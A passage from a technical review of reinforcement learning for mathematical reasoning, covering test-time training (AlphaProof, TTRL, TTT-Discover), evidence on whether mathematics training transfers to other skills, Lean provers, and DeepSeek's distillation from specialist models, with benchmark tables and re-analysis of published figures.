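| Remove an assumption | The same inequality holds for all positive numbers |

The last variant is false, as a = b = c = ½ shows, but AlphaProof can learn from disproving it.

Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by 791 examples of problems and their variants. A separate program makes systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. The system discards anything that isn't valid Lean, then generates more variants from the promising ones, such as those whose text closely resembles the target. It repeats this up to 15 times.

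AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the target and its variants, starting from the fully trained network. The search budget begins at 125 simulations and doubles with each failure, so it grows much faster than in the main training. A quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and the main training, compared with 10% from Mathlib before. When AlphaProof proves the target, it stops working on that problem's variants.

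The results below compare this with the longest ordinary search that Hubert and colleagues report:

| Method | Compute per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The runs in the last row used 1,000 times as much computing per problem as those in the first, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from training rather than extra computing. Comparing them with a plain search of 500 TPU days would separate the two. Hubert and colleagues also trained on the variants of many benchmark problems together, so practice for one problem may have helped with another. On past Olympiad problems, the longest runs beat the 12-hour search by 19.5 percentage points in algebra but only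 6.8 in combinatorics.

The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad was a cleaner test because nobody could have trained on its problems. The developers stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out. Using test-time reinforcement learning, AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, taking two to three days on each. Only five human contestants solved one of these, Problem 6. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the proofs by the official rules and gave them full marks. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and its combined score with AlphaGeometry 2 was one point short of a gold medal.

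### Voting instead of checking

Test-time training outside Lean needs a reward for questions whose answers nobody has supplied. Hubert and colleagues point to LADDER, a system from 2025 that trained on simpler versions of integrals and checked its answers numerically, which is close to their own method. Most questions have no such check. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote instead. Their model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the answer key, and GRPO rewards the attempts that match it. They trained on all the questions in a benchmark, without the answers, and then tested the model on the same questions:

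| Model | 2024 AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A model trained on its own majority-vote answers can become more accurate than its first majority vote, because the vote is repeated during training and becomes more accurate as the model improves. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score.

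On the AIME, the initial vote was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits": if the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them also differ from the wrong answer that won the vote, so they correctly get no reward. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose the right answer is 30, and in ten attempts a model answers 12 twice, 30 once, and seven other numbers once each. Although 12 wins the vote, seven of the ten rewards are correct. GRPO then gives each attempt that answered 12 an advantage of +2 and the correct attempt −0.5, so training on this question moves the model towards a wrong answer. Most of the useful learning presumably comes from questions where the vote was right.

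Some of the gain may not reflect better mathematics either. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. It also wrote more on the easy ones, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems using 624 tokens on average. The untrained model was probably losing many points by rambling or failing to present its answer properly, and a majority vote can correct that without teaching it any mathematics.

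The method works less well on problems beyond the model's knowledge. The same model gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest, and a Mistral model that began at 0.8% on the AIME fell to zero. An unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size also made training fail.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a majority vote can go wrong. A small sample may favour the wrong answer even though the model usually gives the right one, and taking more samples will fix this. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, try to limit the harm from wrong majorities by accepting a majority answer only when agreement is strong. They also use the model's uncertainty to identify attempts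 that are probably wrong, and train the model against those.

With these refinements, training on majority votes can work about as well as training on correct answers. In *TTPO* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with majority votes averaged 62.6% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 61.7% for a rival method that used the correct answers. In a separate test without correct answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the competition questions themselves scored 61.1%, while a model twice its size without this training scored 60.7%. All these questions have short answers that a program can compare. Taking a vote among 64 legal arguments or research plans would first require a way to decide which ones agree.

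### Searching for one record-breaking solution

For some problems, a program can measure how good each solution is, which provides a better signal than a vote. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which applies reinforcement learning to one such problem at a time. The reward might be the speed of a piece of code or the strength of a mathematical bound. The model can therefore learn from small improvements, and the method doesn't need AlphaProof's easier variants of the problem.

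Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but here a thousand failures don't matter if one attempt beats the record. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group),

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the rule favours the best attempt. Suppose three attempts score 1.0 and one scores 1.1. With β at 10, the best attempt has a weight of 1.90 and the others 0.70. With β at 50, the weights are 3.92 and 0.03, so training follows the best attempt almost exclusively. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a large value early on makes training unstable.

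It also saves earlier solutions and uses a formula much like the one in AlphaProof's tree search to choose which one to improve next. Each node is a complete solution instead of a proof state, and its value is the best result that has come from it, not the average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters and made 25,600 attempts per problem, at a cost of about $500. They also made 25,600 independent attempts without training, which is the kind of comparison missing from AlphaProof's results:

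| Problem | Previous best | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 graphics processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

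On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling was enough to beat the record, and training improved the result further. For the graphics processor task, sampling produced a program nearly four times slower than the best human entry, while training produced one 15% faster than that entry. But TTT-Discover missed the record on the second autocorrelation inequality, only tied the best known results for packing circles into a square, and failed to beat the top human entry in another programming contest.

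TTT-Discover depends on a graded reward. A Lean proof either passes or fails, so on an unsolved theorem the method would have no signal to learn from unless someone supplied partial credit or easier variants. Updating a large model for every new problem also takes a lot of compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses less by training only a small model, which proposes high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the complete solutions without further training.

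## Whether mathematics-only training improves other skills

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually makes a language model somewhat better at programming and science questions. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting model, and the same training can make a model worse at following instructions or using tools. Almost all the evidence comes from problems in ordinary language with a short final answer. There is much less evidence on how training on Lean proofs affects a model's other abilities.

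### The same problems, taught in different ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with an audit of more than 20 released reasoning models. They compared the models with their starting points on 12 tests in three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. To summarize each comparison they defined a transferability index:

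index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on the mathematics tests),

where the relative gain on a test is (new score − old score) / old score. If a model goes from 40 to 60 in mathematics, a gain of 50%, and from 50 to 55 elsewhere, a gain of 10%, its index is 20%. Anything above zero counts as positive transfer.

The audit's main finding was that the training method mattered more than the model's size or family. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index, compared with one of the six trained by reinforcement learning. The pattern was much weaker on other reasoning tasks. Eight of the nine imitation models had a positive index there, and the imitation model OpenThinker2-7B scored 24.6%, compared with 10.0% for SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement-learning model of the same size. Some of the printed indices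 are also hard to interpret, because two of the six reinforcement-learning models started from base models that scored zero on both AIME tests, which would make the formula divide by zero.

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned to imitate long worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, and the second imitated solutions that the larger model wrote with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Both sets included only solutions with the right final answer. The third copy was trained without worked solutions, using GRPO for 140 steps with a reward for correct answers.

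| Test | Base model | Imitation, long solutions | Imitation, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
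| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests. The model trained to imitate long solutions did almost as well in mathematics but got worse on seven of the tests. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalizes well, while imitation often causes a model to lose other skills.

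### One planning test and the headline number

The paper prints an index of 79.6% for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning. Applying the formula to the scores gives about 84%, but nearly all of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. The gains on the other three tests were 35%, 37% and 7%. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15%:

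| Training | Printed index | Recomputed | Recomputed without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 83.9% | 15.0% |
| Imitation, long solutions | 68.6% | 85.7% | −0.5% |
| Imitation, short solutions | 741.5% | 741.5% | −24.9% |

The printed 68.6% may be a copying error, since 68.6 is also that model's ACPBench score. The paper also reports an average of 60.0 on other reasoning for the reinforcement-learning model, but its four scores average 51.0. The 741.5% shows another weakness of the index. The formula divides by the gain in mathematics, so a model that hardly improved there, as this one did, can get a high index.

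With ACPBench included, imitating long solutions transfers slightly better than reinforcement learning, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Excluding ACPBench restores reinforcement learning's advantage, but the transfer is much smaller than the paper claims.

There is good reason to leave out ACPBench. It is multiple-choice, and blind guessing among four options would score 25, so the base model's score of 10.7 suggests that it often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 54.3 for the same base model, but after similar training their model scored 66.1, nearly the same as the 65.4 in the original experiment.

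CoQA has a similar effect on the index for tasks that need little reasoning, which falls from 29% to 5% without it. Gains in percentage points are less sensitive to a low starting score. Leaving out ACPBench, the reinforcement-learning model gained an average of 9.5 points on other reasoning and 26.1 in mathematics. The model that imitated long solutions gained 0.9 points on other reasoning. So reinforcement learning in mathematics did improve other reasoning, by a little over a third as much as it improved mathematics.

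The very low scores of the imitation models need the same caution. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, the finished model that Alibaba released, which can answer with or without long reasoning:

| Qwen3-14B | CoQA | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning on | 2.6 | 42.9 | 5.5 |
| Long reasoning off | 44.1 | 90.5 | 70.7 |

Both rows come from the same parameters, so the model can't have forgotten how to answer questions about a passage. It probably wrote pages of reasoning where the scoring program expected a few words. The imitation models' scores of 1.7 on CoQA and 2.3 on HaluEval look similar, and some of what the paper calls forgetting is probably this habit of answering at length. Users would still find such a model annoying, but a different prompt might recover skills that the model still has.

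### How far training moved the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model. One measure was KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token and is zero if they are identical. On MATH-500, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation of short solutions. On IFEval, a non-mathematical benchmark, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

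Another measure was how highly the base model would have ranked each token in a response written by the trained model. The average rank shift was about one place after reinforcement learning, compared with 10.6 after imitation of short solutions. In one example, the models were asked to write an email resigning from a job. The reinforcement-learning model wrote a normal email, and only 14 of its tokens changed rank. An imitation model discussed what the user might want, repeated itself for about 3,000 tokens and stopped without writing the email.

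They also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. On mathematics, reinforcement learning changed these less than imitation did (8.5 compared with 19.2 for long solutions, on a scale specific to this method). On tasks that need little reasoning, the changes were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2) even though the scores were very different, so this measure explains little of the damage.

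Reinforcement learning would be expected to change a model less than imitation does. The model trains on its own attempts, so each update raises or lowers the probability of something it already writes, while imitation pulls it towards another model's style. But the imitation runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which makes each update larger and may explain some of the extra drift.

### Repeating the experiment on two models

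Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained on the same collection of mathematics problems in 2026, using Qwen3-14B-Base again and also Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Both models trained with GRPO for 200 steps:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
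| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Huan and colleagues' index for other reasoning, with one mathematics test swapped for another, is about 20% for Qwen and −34% for Gemma. The Gemma figure is unstable because Gemma gained so little in mathematics. Both models also got worse at following instructions and on both safety tests.

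The two runs differ in more than model family. Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model came straight from pretraining and had more easy improvements left to make. Even the mathematics result was hard to reproduce. Qwen reached only 33.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7 in the original experiment, even though the original run was shorter and used very similar settings.

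The results for imitation were closer to the original finding. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma on all 14. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that the worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, whose style suits a smaller Qwen better than Gemma. In mathematics, however, imitation worked far better than reinforcement learning for Qwen, which scored 63.0 on AIME 2024 after imitation.

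They also added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's reinforcement learning. This raised its score on CodeContests from 23.6 to 30.2. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, rose from 33.1 to 46.2, a larger gain than on any of the programming tests.

### Short solutions and long ones

Imitation doesn't always do this much damage. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching mathematics and found that the length of the worked solutions made a large difference. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before and after other researchers had fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples. The 817 examples for LIMO were all mathematics. Those for s1.1 were mostly mathematics, with a few exam questions on subjects such as law and English. Zhou and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the s1.1 solutions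 at about 419 tokens each and trained another copy on the same questions:

| Test | Before | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, shortened solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

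A model trained on 817 mathematics problems seems to pick up the habit of reasoning at length, checking its steps and trying alternatives, and to use it on other tasks. The problems themselves are unlikely to teach it much about logic grids. On LogiQA, LIMO's answers were more than five times as long as the original model's. These runs were also brief and started from a model that already followed instructions well, which may be why they avoided the losses that Huan and colleagues saw on LiveCodeBench.

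Training on ordinary short solutions gave poor results. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on mathematics mixed with general conversation, and both scored lower on six of the eight general reasoning tests than a version trained on conversation alone. Continued pretraining on mathematical text did better, with one model improving on six of the eight tests, though another improved on only four.

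A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning improved from 54.8 to 63.9 on LogiQA and from 79.8 to 91.4 on HumanEval, but its GPQA score did not change. Longer answers can't explain these gains, because the model's answers stayed the same length on LogiQA and became shorter on HumanEval. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a model trained on 100 hard mathematics problems also gave shorter answers on new problems from the same field.

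### Where the transfer runs out

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 released models with the models they were trained from and found an average gain of 2.87 points in the fields they had trained on and an average loss of 3.19 points in other fields. But only five of the 18 had trained on mathematics alone. Those five gained an average of 1.7 points outside mathematics, though without one of them the average is about zero.

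The controlled experiment in *Breaking Barriers* is more informative. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 mathematics problems gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It improved at programming, so the loss came from questions about law, finance, medicine and facts in tables. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. The 1.4-point gain is statistically significant, although *Breaking Barriers* presents the run as further evidence that generalization is weak.

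The models' starting points may explain the difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had probably picked up the habits that transfer best before the experiment began. Neither the Llama model nor the base model in Huan and colleagues' experiment had been through that training.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from one of the six fields in their Guru collection. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever field they had trained on. They hardly improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, or answering questions about tables unless they had trained on that kind of task. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports the same pattern for a smaller Qwen model.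 Training on any field improved its mathematics, its science improved less readily, and its performance on logic and puzzles barely improved with training in other fields.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. Pretraining data includes a huge amount of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helps base models use that knowledge, but it includes far fewer logic grids. The strongest evidence is a logic-grid test on which two 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6, while one trained on all six fields scored 39.4. However, the test gives partial credit, so filling in the grid at random should score well above 1. The mathematics models probably failed to present their answers in the required form, and the true gap in logical ability may be much smaller.

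Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. When the same group trained a model on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its HumanEval score fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

Small differences between studies mean little because measurements vary so much. Three groups tested what appears to be the same released model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues measured its GPQA score at 29.3, Cheng, Hao and colleagues at 36.0, and Zhou and colleagues at 51.0. Depending on which score is right, mathematics training either worsened the model's performance on science questions or greatly improved it.

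Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, and most of them agree. Reinforcement learning on mathematics helps most with programming and science, and it helps models with little earlier training in reasoning more than models with a lot. The effects on law, medicine and conversation are small or negative, except for large gains on tests where the starting model could barely produce a readable answer.

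### New ability, or ability that was already there

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches a model new ways to reason or brings out abilities it already gained in pretraining. The second effect, often called elicitation, would work by making good but rare behaviour common.

Experiments with faulty rewards provide the most striking evidence for elicitation. Cheng, Hao and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that Qwen models made significant gains in mathematics when the rewards were random or even known to be wrong. Other experiments used a single training example, or no answers at all. A random reward contains no information about which attempts were right, so it can't teach a model mathematics. Any lasting improvement must come from something the model could already do, such as settling on one style of answer. These effects were much weaker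 in other model families. Most of the transfer experiments above used Qwen, so their gains may also come partly from elicitation. Training on Huan and colleagues' problems with random rewards would show how much of the improvement in science and programming depends on learning mathematics.

A second kind of evidence comes from giving the untrained model many more attempts. If training only makes rare successes common, the base model should eventually solve everything the trained model can. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted the share it solved at least once:

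| Test | One attempt: before | One attempt: after | 1,024 attempts: before | 1,024 attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (from Reasoning Gym) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained one on AIME 2024, which fits the elicitation view, but not on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each gap is just two problems. On BoxNet, the trained model is ahead by a larger margin, even though it was trained only on mathematics.

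People who think training can add ability cite results like BoxNet. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their models solved logic grids that the base models could not, even with many attempts. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. They also found that sampling more randomly from the trained model recovers some of the lost range. Other researchers have reported that models trained for much longer find strategies their base models never produce, mainly on tasks where those base models are weak.

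A higher score with 1,024 attempts still doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises the success rate to once in 500, that chance becomes 87%, even though the model could already solve the problem. The test has a different flaw on multiple-choice questions, where a model can succeed by guessing repeatedly. The untrained Qwen model "solved" every GPQA question within 1,024 attempts, a result that reflects guessing more than knowledge of science.

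Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the solutions. They used a language model to sort 16 attempts at each of 240 questions by strategy, counting searching through every case and simplifying with algebra, for example, as different strategies. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 attempts. These results are also compatible with elicitation, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

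### How one run can both help and harm

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical account of why the same training helps with some tasks and harms others. They treat each answer as two choices, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics favours certain strategies, and the preference spreads to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, with perfect execution, the chance of success on a new question becomes

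(base model's probability of favoured strategies that work here) / (base model's probability of all favoured strategies).

Suppose that on a new question the base model searches every case 50% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and uses binary search 20% of the time. Suppose also that mathematics training leads it to use only the last two, in the same ratio as before. If only binary search works on this question, the chance of success rises from 20% to 20 / (30 + 20) = 40%. If only searching every case works, the chance drops from 50% to zero. The model has then forgotten a skill without losing any knowledge, because it has stopped choosing the strategy that uses that skill.

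The same theory explains why imitation tends to cause more forgetting. Reinforcement learning makes every rewarded strategy more likely while keeping the base model's proportions among them, whereas imitation makes only the strategies in the examples more likely. Real models don't satisfy the theory's assumptions, and it can't predict which test scores will fall. But it fits the mixture of gains and losses better than a single explanation based on general reasoning.

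*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found a similar division in models trained only on artificial tasks. Their preference for analysing a problem's structure carried over to mathematics, but they still needed practice in mathematics to carry it out well. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles alone, using imitation and reinforcement learning, and the share of hard Olympiad problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%. The puzzles contained no mathematics problems, so the model must already have had the mathematical knowledge. Both sides of the elicitation dispute could reasonably cite this result as support.

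The dispute over where these abilities come from matters more for predicting transfer than for assessing what a model can do. A model that solves a problem in one attempt is more useful, and potentially more dangerous, than one that needs a thousand, whatever the source of the ability. But if mathematics training mostly brings out existing abilities, its effect on programming or biology depends mainly on what the base model already knows about those subjects.

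### Training on formal proofs

The experiments so far trained models by rewarding correct final answers, and Lean training may have different effects. A whole-proof generator that reasons in ordinary language before it writes Lean gets practice at both, so its planning skills could plausibly carry over. A prover that receives a proof state and returns one tactic may get no practice at reasoning in ordinary language. Ren and colleagues found that a prover improved when it was allowed to reason first, which shows that informal reasoning helps formal proof but not whether training on formal proof improves informal reasoning.

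*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes closest to testing this, though it doesn't use Lean. A model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a program checked them exactly. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, while imitation alone left it at 82%. Its score on MATH-500 rose much more, from 13% to 65%, but imitation accounted for most of that gain, and the low starting score suggests that the original model had trouble with the answer format. Machine-checked practice therefore gave a modest gain on informal problems, but all of them were mathematical.

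In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) show that even moving between two areas of mathematics within Lean can be difficult. They wanted to teach a 7-billion-parameter Olympiad prover to prove theorems about optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity. Fine-tuning it on about 40,000 pairs of a proof state and a tactic, taken from formal proofs in textbooks on convex and real analysis, made it worse, even on the optimization problems it was supposed to learn.

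The prover had learned to write tactics in the style of the textbooks, but not to tell when they were useful. Take this inequality for positive numbers *u* and *v*:

Σ (u log(u/v) − u + v) ≥ 0.

A tempting tactic splits the sum into Σ (u log(u/v) − u) and Σ v. The prover can easily show that the second part is positive, but the first can be negative (it equals −1 for a single pair u = v = 1), and the prover can use the rest of its budget trying to prove it. Since Lean accepts such steps, they fill the search tree with dead ends.

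Li and colleagues got better results from expert iteration, which let the prover find its own proofs of the new theorems in its own style. They then trained it to prefer tactics that had led to finished proofs over ones that were valid but led nowhere. On 400 optimization problems, with the same search budget of 32 passes, the results were as follows:

| Prover | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Original Olympiad prover | 32.00% |
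| After expert iteration | 50.00% |
| After preference training as well | 55.25% |

The finished prover did as well as before on miniF2F and solved 49 problems on ProofNet, a set of general undergraduate mathematics problems, up from 42. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning learned from optimization carries over to other fields. But the training material also included theorems from across Mathlib and about 7,000 problems in analysis and linear algebra, so some of the ProofNet gain may come from direct practice in those subjects. The experiment does show that developers can extend a prover without making it worse at Olympiad mathematics, but it included no tests outside Lean.

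Leanstral's bug-finding is the best example of a prover doing something useful beyond mathematics, but it is weak evidence of skill transfer. Mistral AI trained the model partly as a coding agent, and checking properties of code in Lean is close to what it practised. Its training also began with what Mistral AI calls mid-training, which normally means further training of an already pretrained model. Nobody can tell how much the proof training contributed without running the same bug hunt on that earlier model.

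None of these projects directly tested skill transfer by measuring how well a prover answers questions about law or medicine before and after Lean training. Results from Zhou and colleagues hint that heavy specialization would do harm. They report that when they fine-tuned models on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples as the last stage of training, the models could easily lose the ability to understand other instructions. They mixed in general conversation to prevent this, but a developer who only wants proofs has little reason to do so. A prover that fails to answer a question about contract law may still have the knowledge, as the example of Qwen3-14B's two modes suggests, and a little fine-tuning might restore its ability to answer.

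### Models built without a broad base

All the transfer experiments on ordinary mathematics problems started from models already trained on a broad range of text. When one of these models improves at science after mathematics training, it is using science it learned earlier. The results therefore apply fairly directly to a prover built on a general-purpose model, such as the larger prover that Ren and colleagues trained, but much less to a model trained from scratch on mathematics.

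AlphaGeometry is the extreme case. Its language model was trained only on generated geometry problems, written in a special notation that can't express anything else. If training mainly brings out knowledge a model already has, getting better at placing points would not help this model with chemistry or law, because it has no knowledge of either.

AlphaProof is harder to classify because its pretraining included code. Code contains English comments and documentation, and programs deal with subjects as different as payrolls and protein sequences. The network may therefore have a fair amount of general knowledge and some programming ability, but Hubert and colleagues tested it on theorem proving. An informative experiment would measure its programming ability after pretraining, after fine-tuning on Mathlib, and again after reinforcement learning. If the score rose at the last stage, proof training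 would have improved a skill outside mathematics without the help of a general-purpose base model. If the score fell to zero, measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the skill would still be worthwhile.

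## What passes between specialist provers and general-purpose models

DeepSeek builds its general-purpose models partly by distilling specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields. But developers depend on specialists for formal proof much less than they did in 2024. A general-purpose model with a good connection to Lean can now prove more theorems than leading specialist provers, often at a lower price.

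### Merging a team of specialists

DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, describes an early form of the method:

1. DeepSeek makes several copies of one base model and trains each in a single field, such as mathematics, programming or web search, with a large amount of reinforcement learning.
2. Each specialist writes answers to questions in its field.
3. A general model learns to imitate all these answers.
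4. The general model goes through reinforcement learning on tasks from all the fields together.

After the third step, the general model scored slightly below the specialists in their own fields, and the fourth step closed the gap. Unlike AlphaProof, each of these specialists starts as a copy of a broadly trained model.

DeepSeek also added proof training to a variant called V3.2-Speciale in a different way, by reusing the graded proofs and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, its model for writing and judging proofs in ordinary language. This did not require a finished prover as a teacher.

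*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the successor, which keeps the specialists but replaces the fourth step with on-policy distillation. Here the general model, or student, writes its own answer to a question. A specialist, or teacher, then goes through that answer and gives, at each point, the probability it would have assigned to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With more than ten teachers, the quantity to minimize is

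loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i),

where wᵢ is the weight on each teacher and KL is the divergence between two sets of probabilities, which Huan and colleagues used to measure how far training had moved a model.

Suppose the student has written "n² is even, so n is" and gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.5 each, while the mathematics teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.51. If the student shifts to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence drops to 0.04. The student is corrected in this way at every token, whereas GRPO would give the whole answer a single score. Using only the probabilities of the token the student chose takes less computation, but DeepSeek found that this gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the probabilities of all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

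The student also learns from its own mistakes this way. A model trained only to imitate the specialists' finished answers has few examples of how to recover from its own bad steps, because those answers rarely contain them. DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the performance losses that come from averaging the specialists' parameters or from reinforcement learning on a mixture of fields.

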